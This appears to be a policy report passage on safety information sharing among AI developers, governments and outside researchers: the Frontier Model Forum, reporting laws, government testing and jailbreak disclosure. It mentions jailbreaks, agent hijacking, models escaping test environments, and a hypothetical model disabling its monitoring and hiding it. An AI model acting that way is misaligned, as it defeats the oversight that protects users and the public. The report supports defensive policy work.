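### Would AI developers share a common fate?

Most of INPO's founders served customers in their own regions, so an accident at one plant did not send its customers to another member. AI developers lack this advantage, since a person who stops trusting one chatbot can switch to a rival's within a minute. The aviation system is also an imperfect precedent, because a pilot can report without an employer's permission, while an AI company would normally have to approve a warning about its own model.

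The oil industry is a closer comparison, since its companies compete directly and guard their technology. According to early reports, insurance premiums for deepwater rigs rose by up to 50 percent after the Deepwater Horizon spill, so the accident also cost rivals that had no part in it. The oil spill commission still expected an organisation like INPO to be harder to build for oil, because the industry was more fragmented and companies might not want competitors to inspect their equipment. The commission also insisted that such an organisation be independent of the industry's main lobbying group. An industry representative had told the commission that this group's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

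Whether an accident at one AI developer would hurt the others probably depends on the kind of accident. If one company's model helped an attacker kill many people, lawmakers would be unlikely to restrict only that company, especially if the same attack worked on other models. If a company exposed private conversations through its own carelessness, its rivals might gain customers. Those customers could arrive within days, while new laws could take years, so a manager under pressure to meet this quarter's sales target may give more weight to the customers.

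Legal protection would not remove every reason for silence. Some people in AI safety argue that developers withhold safety research for commercial as well as legal reasons. OpenAI's partial account of its grading mistake is one example. Private exchange might make a company's lawyers and press office more willing to approve a disclosure, because the public would not see it. But it would give the information directly to competitors. Limits on use, like those in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, help only partly, because an engineer who learns how a rival trains its models can't forget it when working on the next product.

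Developers have the most reason to share information about attacks by outsiders, because these attacks threaten several companies and reveal little about how any of them builds its models. They have much less reason to admit their own training mistakes.

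## What do AI companies share with one another now?

Rival AI developers share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose six members exchange warnings under a private agreement. The companies publicly promised to do so in 2023, agreed on terms in 2025, and have published little about the results.

### From a promise to an agreement

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. One of the commitments was to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities, safety concerns and attempts to get around safeguards.

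Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in the same month as the first commitments. AIwire (2023) reported that membership was open to organisations that develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and take part in joint work. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) wanted secure channels for sharing information, but company lawyers and technical experts first had to define what rivals could exchange. In the meantime, the FMF tested information sharing with findings that its members were already publishing. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models. All six members signed the information-sharing agreement in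 March 2025, 20 months after the FMF's launch.

### How companies scored on the 2023 promise

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in documents that the 16 signatories had made public by the end of 2024. Two people scored each company separately and agreed in about 76 percent of cases, and the whole team settled the rest. Four of the indicators concerned information sharing:

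| Indicator | Companies that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 | 56.3% |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | 43.8% |
| Shares information with government | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence of sharing. Every company earned it by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), and Wang and colleagues weren't sure that members shared information about risks there. Most of the seven companies in the third row qualified through the FMF. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the government indicator, which they did by signing agreements that let the institute test their models.

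These scores measure only what companies disclosed. A company could score zero despite sharing warnings privately, or score well after joining a forum it never used. The FMF's members averaged 74 percent across all 30 indicators, compared with 41 percent for the other signatories. Membership may have helped, since the FMF publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, but its members are also among the richest companies on the list and can afford to document what they do.

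Wang and colleagues blamed much of the uncertainty on the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor compliance. They suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment. Their evidence ends three months before the FMF's members signed their agreement, so the scores cannot show whether the agreement helped.

### What the FMF agreement covers

The text of the agreement is not public, so outsiders have to rely on the FMF's descriptions. Information must fall into one of three categories:

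- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws**, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means corrupting the material a model learns from.
- **Threats** of unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it, including details of the people responsible and the technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and the ability of a model to act autonomously.

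These categories fit attacks by outsiders better than a developer's own mistakes. Accidentally grading a model's chain of thought might count as a "weakness", but all the published examples in that category are attacks or ways around safeguards. A safety test that has stopped working doesn't clearly fit any category either.

The Frontier Model Forum lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use shared information. Eight are threat detection, incident response plans, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding and repairing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. The ninth is "safe development of models", which includes creating artificial training data to fix a known safety gap. This allows a company to use a rival's information in training a commercial product, and the rival would find it hard to tell whether the company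 had used it only for safety.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, requests about biology or hacking that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

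### Has the sharing made models safer?

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum went further and reported that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither this statement nor the February update includes a figure or an example of a fault that a company fixed after a warning.

The claim is plausible. Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so a collection of them should help a safeguard team find weaknesses. But the FMF has an interest in reporting success, and only its members can check the claim. They could all be sending useful warnings every week, or one or two could be sending most of them. The published descriptions also don't specify how quickly warnings arrive, whether members must report anything, or what happens to a company that misuses a rival's information.

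The FMF could answer some of these questions without revealing secrets by publishing the number of warnings, how many members sent at least one, the typical delay between discovery and delivery, and the share of warnings that led a recipient to change something. NASA publishes comparable counts for aviation reports without identifying pilots. Until the FMF does the same, outsiders can conclude from its evidence that members have exchanged useful material, but can tell little about whether members could warn one another within hours.

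### Who is outside the agreement

SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, was not among the six companies in the exchange in May 2026. Its predecessor, xAI, had not signed the 2023 commitments either. Several companies that signed them, including Nvidia, Cohere and IBM, are also outside the FMF. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are outside it too.

If an FMF member discovers that a jailbreak also works on Grok, it can still contact SpaceXAI directly. But the two companies would first have to settle what SpaceXAI may do with the information, a delay the agreement was meant to avoid. The member may not know whom to contact at a smaller developer. Under the FMF's original membership criteria, a company with weak safety practices might not qualify for warnings, even though it needs them most.

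In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Three months later, it was still working on this expansion. Sharing more widely also increases the risk that a jailbreak will leak.

### Sharing information about distillation

The response to distillation shows how far rival AI companies will cooperate when they have a strong commercial reason. In February 2026, three FMF members separately disclosed attempts to copy their models. Google's threat intelligence group published a report on 12 February, and OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China the same day. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

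Distillation threatens a developer's revenue, but it can also be a safety problem. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told Congress in written evidence that a distilled copy can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards (*Meserole CIP AI Security Landscape Testimony*, 2026). If whoever made the copy releases it for anyone to download, criminals can use those abilities without a company watching for misuse.

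By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the FMF to share information that would help detect distillation, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This is the clearest outside report that the FMF's channel carries warnings about a current threat.

The cooperation was limited. On 4 June, Meserole told a House subcommittee that antitrust law had forced the FMF to be cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and said, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it," according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

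Suppose someone uses the same payment details to open accounts at three AI companies. If one company shares those details, the other two can search for matching accounts and each decide what to do. But if all three agree to cut off the reseller that supplied the accounts, they are jointly deciding whom to serve, which raises harder antitrust questions.

Companies can act alone. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work, told the same hearing that Google had taken down a network called IPIDEA in January. Its users routed their traffic through other people's home internet connections to hide where it came from. She said the takedown disrupted more than 500 groups that had used the network for purposes including distillation. But Meserole told the subcommittee that the information needed to counter distillation was spread across many firms.

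He also linked distillation to China's progress in AI. He said foreign models had once trailed American ones by 12 to 18 months, and the gap had shrunk to about four to six months as a large distillation industry emerged. The timing fits his argument but doesn't show how much of the progress came from copying, since foreign developers also improved their own methods. He also had a reason to stress the threat when he asked Congress for clearer antitrust guidance, because the organisation he heads is funded by the companies whose models others copy.

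Distillation should have been one of the easiest subjects for FMF members to share information about, since outsiders were copying several members' models and each member stood to lose money. But reports of sharing came about six weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, and members had not discussed a joint response by June.

### Testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in simulated situations that gave a model a chance to help with a crime, flatter a deluded user or resist human oversight. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on jailbreaks, invented facts, deceptive behaviour and conflicting instructions.

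Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with dangerous requests, including ones about biological weapons. However, o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, and it was the only model from either company that did not struggle with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI found that the Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less reliably than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70 percent of factual questions designed to provoke errors, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

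The exercise gave each developer a test it could not have produced alone, designed by people with different assumptions about what might go wrong. Outsiders could also read the results, unlike anything sent through the FMF. But the models were already in public use when testing began, so any warning came too late to influence the decision to release them. The two companies also used different tests, so their results don't provide a fair ranking.

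### The planned standards body

The companies' more recent cooperation concerns common rules. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he saw no need for an antitrust waiver, though AI companies disagree about this. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. Talks about a standards body had already begun by then, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

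The idea had been public since 14 July, when Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision. The three AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

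On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead with the group without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch had been reported by early December.

李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* describes an AI safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The body would support independent testing before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, turn companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and certify outside auditors. The working group had not decided who could join or whether the body should test models itself, which would overlap with CAISI's work. The group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of freely downloadable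 models in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that the founders could use the standards to keep such competitors out.

This body could fix one weakness of the 2023 commitments, because an auditor with a specific standard can check whether a company kept them. Fixing it depends on enforcement powers, which Stan notes the companies have not set out. The body would do less for rapid warnings, because none of its four tasks creates a channel between safety teams at rival companies. Rules for incident reports might help if they required companies to notify other developers as well as an authority.

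The plan also departs from Meserole's advice to Congress in June to strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions. All three companies behind the new body belong to the FMF. One person who had worked with the FMF was sceptical for a different reason, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by setting up another organisation.

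## What do governments learn from AI companies, and what do they pass back?

Governments learn about dangerous AI systems when laws require developers to report certain incidents, and when companies volunteer information or let officials test their models. Officials who hear from several companies could warn each one about problems found at the others, but few current arrangements are designed for that.

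### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The report can be brief, but it must give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. Officials could learn more from these summaries than from the incident reports, because the summaries can cover models that nobody outside the company can test.

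New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses some of the same definitions but sets a shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for these reports. Meta refused to sign the code but is still legally required to report serious incidents.

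| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, with Commission enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Main triggers | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer outside a test and so raises catastrophic risk | Nearly the same | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious security breaches, including theft of weights |
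| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority in urgent cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
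| Confidentiality | Reports exempt from the state's public records law | General records exemptions for trade secrets and details that would endanger life | Officials must protect trade secrets and confidential information |
| May the recipient warn other developers? | Developers are not among the listed recipients of reports | No duty to warn them; the office publishes annual reports | No duty to warn them; confidentiality rules limit the details |

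The two state laws omit some of the events that rivals most need to hear about. According to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, unauthorised access to a model's weights must be reported in New York only if it results in death or injury, and California has the same condition. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model without triggering a report under either law. The EU code covers such theft but allows five days to report it, while a rival might have only hours to block the same intruder. OpenAI's accidental grading of its models' reasoning would probably not have counted as a reportable incident under either state law or the EU code.

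Suppose a Californian developer discovers on 1 March that one of its models has been disabling its monitoring during ordinary work and hiding this, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The developer must report it by 16 March. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists who may then receive the report: the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Rival developers are not on the list, even if they train their models in a similar way. The statute does not expressly forbid a general warning that leaves out the company's details, but no official has to write one. The state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, so a rival might first read about the problem many months later.

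The federal government could still override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Hochul signed the first version of RAISE days later, as the National Law Review notes. An executive order cannot overturn a state law. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York's new office may accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so a single report might satisfy both governments. But if a court or Congress struck down the state requirements without replacing them, American officials would depend mostly on what companies chose to tell them.

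### Testing agreements

Officials who can test a model themselves don't have to wait for the company's report. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to such testing in 2024 with the body now called CAISI. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models so that CAISI could assess them before release. UK AISI also tests models before release under voluntary agreements.

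This testing has produced quick results for the companies tested. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. By combining them with a way of hijacking the agent, CAISI could take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI's findings reached OpenAI quickly enough to be useful, but other developers of similar agents learned of them later, when OpenAI chose to publish.

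### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and certain infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The period was 90 days in an earlier draft. A bank with early access could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals can use the model to find them.

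The terms of the access framework are secret. On 9 September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials are allowed to use what they learn against the developer or pass it to a competitor.

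The order also led to Gold Eagle, a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that the government had overstated what Gold Eagle could do, though it might help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. Gold Eagle covers flaws that AI models find in other software, so a developer that discovered a jailbreak, or discovered that a model was hiding its abilities, would have no obvious reason to report it there.

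### What companies' own policies promise

Developers' safety policies also include a few promises to notify governments. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to notifying "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's basic safeguards. Google DeepMind says it aims to tell the authorities if a model reaches a dangerous capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Google DeepMind would itself decide whether its safeguards had failed.

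SB 53 could lead developers to make such promises vaguer. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that firmly promises to inform the government within a day therefore takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by writing "we may consider informing".

### The missing AI-ISAC

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the Department of Homeland Security responsible for setting up the AI-ISAC. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts this as one of the plan's 103 recommendations. The administration has since launched Gold Eagle and an AI task force, but it has not presented either as the AI-ISAC.

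The obvious agency to build an AI-ISAC is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security and already works with infrastructure operators. Yet Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the task force have left CISA out. Experts warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with those operators.

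CISA does have a procedure for handling AI reports. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies, published an AI playbook in January 2025 after two exercises with government and industry specialists. In outline, a report goes through five steps:

1. The company describes what it saw, which AI system the attackers targeted, how they worked and what it has done in response.
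2. It marks the report with a colour code that limits how far CISA may pass it on, and submits it.
3. CISA checks the information, adds what it knows from other sources and looks for other organisations at risk.
4. It shares a version with companies, agencies or foreign partners, without the sender's identity where necessary.
5. If the threat is serious, it brings the affected parties together to agree on a response.

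This is close to what a hub for AI safety warnings would do, and step 4 passes warnings on to others, which the three reporting laws don't provide for. But the playbook covers cybersecurity, so it is better suited to reports of stolen access keys than to reports that a model failed a test for deception. It is also voluntary and relies on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), that act was close to expiring in mid-November 2026, while the task force was discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

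### What the accord and the Paris Call commit companies to share

Two political agreements in the autumn of 2026 might have filled some of these gaps. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI, on 29 September. It sets out four layers of control, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

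- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

These reports stay within each company and its auditor. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could build the personal relationships a network needs. But the accord does not commit them to tell one another or the government about incidents. It creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. The six companies were already following several of the accord's practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

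The Paris Call, signed on 9 November, states that signatories "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). But they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, incidents in which humans lose control of an AI system, and early signs of serious harm, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They don't promise to send a particular kind of warning by a particular time. Developers do commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and governments commit to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

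The Paris Call covers information sharing among AI companies as well as between companies and governments, so it at least describes the right network. Its limited membership is a larger problem. The published list has nine governments, including the UK, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, although its early count of signatories was slightly different. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call.

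### Can officials pass on secret intelligence?

US officials can normally show classified information only to someone who has a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know. In an emergency, the head of an agency may disclose it to people without clearances when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. For ordinary warnings, an agency can remove the parts that reveal its sources and release the rest. For example, an AI company can block an attacker's network address without knowing how a spy agency found it.

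Some advocates want to make this flow more regular. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, called for the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), a designation can bring real-time threat intelligence and help with incident response, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expected frontier models to be covered eventually and predicted a bureaucratic fight over who would lead.

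Officials can also turn what they learn into general advice. In October 2026, CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on keeping models from escaping the closed environments used to test them. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. Such guidance can reach every developer without exposing any company's secrets. But it came more than two months after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI began disclosing such escapes, a pace better suited to lasting lessons than to urgent warnings.

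### Can officials pass one company's finding to another?

US law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. An institute that finds a weakness at company A therefore needs A's permission to describe it to company B, or has to leave out A's trade secrets.

Testing agreements can also let a government institute warn one developer about a weakness it found in another's model, without revealing where it found it. Suppose CAISI finds a jailbreak in developer A's unreleased model and also has access to developer B's model. It can try the jailbreak on B's model and, if it works, report it to B as a flaw in B's own product. B learns what to repair, but not that A's model failed first or that A has an unreleased model. The institutes already had the material for this from the contest on hijacking AI agents, where they received every successful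 attack.

Company A might still object if its own staff had found the jailbreak, because B would benefit from their work for free. A testing agreement could settle this beforehand by letting the institute reuse attacks but not information about how A trains or protects its models. Without such a clause, officials would have to negotiate after finding the flaw, and B might not be told during the days when it most needed to know.

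### When the listener can also punish

Companies may become less candid if the official who receives their warnings can also penalise them. New York's new office will receive incident reports, register developers, charge them fees and write regulations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Companies must file the reports that the law clearly requires, but their lawyers have a strong incentive to read the definition of an incident narrowly. Reporting near misses is voluntary, and companies may choose not to do it if the office might respond with an investigation.

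Federal testing has a milder version of the problem. CAISI is not a regulator, but it is part of the Commerce Department. On 12 June, the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Whatever the reason, a company deciding how much to show CAISI could reasonably wonder who else in the department will see it.

The clearest evidence for this concern comes from aviation, where pilots began to report in large numbers only after their reports went to NASA instead of the regulator. But those pilots were individuals protecting their licences. A large company may worry less about a $1 million fine than about a delayed product or a lawsuit, so sending reports to a neutral body might change its behaviour less than it changed the pilots'.

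The opposite danger is that officials who rely on goodwill see only what companies want to show them. There is little public evidence that the companies' 2023 promises to the White House led them to share information with governments. An official who receives no warnings cannot tell whether no problems occurred or companies did not report them. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Two weeks earlier, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had argued for closer collaboration with industry and warned against overregulation (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

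The two positions conflict less if different officials receive different information. Aviation and nuclear power both work this way, protecting routine reports but not reports of the most serious cases. For AI, a regulator could receive reports of serious incidents, with penalties for hiding them, and a body with no power to punish could receive reports of near misses and uncertain test results. CAISI could be that body if a binding rule prevented the rest of the Commerce Department from using voluntary reports for enforcement.

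The rule would need an exception for imminent danger, and a company might then withhold findings that could trigger the exception. A penalty for concealment deters this only if someone outside management can reveal what the company knew. The whistleblower channels promised in Paris could therefore matter more to officials than the declaration's vague language on sharing, if governments set them up and employees trust them.

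## How can an outside researcher get a warning to the people who can act?

An outside researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model has to work out whom to tell at each company whose models may share the flaw, with no assurance of a reply. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, emailed the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request. His screenshots included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that he received only an automated reply.

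### Whom to contact

Government testers have a much easier time getting warnings to developers. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. The law firm Burges Salmon links such speed to the testers' deep access and sustained contact with the company, which independent researchers usually lack.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. The table shows the options in August 2026.

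| Company | Where a jailbreak report can go | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private bounty for biological risks; Safety Bug Bounty, mainly for misbehaving or hijacked agents | The first requires acceptance and a non-disclosure agreement (NDA); the second excludes most general jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | The first requires acceptance and an NDA; the second is unpaid and covers only cyber |
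| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form inside the product | No way to explain the method and no promise of action |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | Safety email address | Bounty programme excludes model issues |

OpenAI has somewhat widened the route for outside researchers to report flaws. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications for two months and offered $25,000 for one prompt that made the model answer five biosafety questions. OpenAI has since made the programme permanent and now pays up to $50,000, but researchers still have to be accepted. Its Safety Bug Bounty may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm, though it excludes bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact".

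Anthropic's cyber programme is the most open of these programmes. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, report it to other affected developers, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure after an alleged cyber jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to Claude Fable 5. Another possible reason is that software owners can repair a flaw once they know about it, whereas nobody can withdraw instructions for a biological weapon once they have spread.

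Smaller companies are often harder to reach. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them. Ten mentioned model extraction (copying a model through its answers), and nine of those accepted reports of it. The numbers are small and describe written policies, not how staff respond to emails, but companies seem more willing to hear about threats to their own property than about their models helping criminals.

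### What the researcher risks

To test whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, which breaks the developer's usage policy. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. There is less evidence of actual bans. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe legal risk but no ban, though they had good reason to mention any they knew of. Still, a researcher whose work depends on an account may decide not to risk a ban by running such tests.

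A safe harbour would reduce this risk if it clearly covered the test. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18 percent of the others. But a clause that protects security research may not protect someone testing for jailbreaks if the same policy excludes jailbreaks.

The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that developers can adopt. It authorises testing and offers legal protection, but researchers have to check whether the developer has adopted it.

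Under an NDA, a researcher may report a flaw and then be unable to warn anyone else. Anthropic's bounty program for weapons risks forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even fixed ones, without the company's consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether someone who has signed such an agreement may tell another developer that the same jailbreak works on its model.

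A researcher with a jailbreak that works on several models would therefore be wise to notify the other developers and a government testing institute before signing anything. This order makes little sense as a safety procedure, because the company with the best-paid programme might be told last.

### One report for several developers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith testing, and a centre to coordinate the response when one flaw affects many models. A standard report would give engineers what they need to reproduce a problem. Legal protection would make researchers more willing to send the report, and with a coordinating centre they would not have to find every affected company themselves.

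*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, provides evidence for the first and third parts. The researchers compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had 7 to 53 fields. Most had a field for the model's name but not for its version or how the user had reached it. Engineers need those details because the same model can behave differently in different products. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports.

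Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes. Some had found flaws that affected several developers and asked the team where to report them. The team often had to direct them to several forms, each requiring different information. Eight of the 12 systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but the team found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors.

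This is good evidence that reporting is slow and confusing, but it does not show how many flaws remained unfixed as a result. The team also built the tool that performs best in its comparison.

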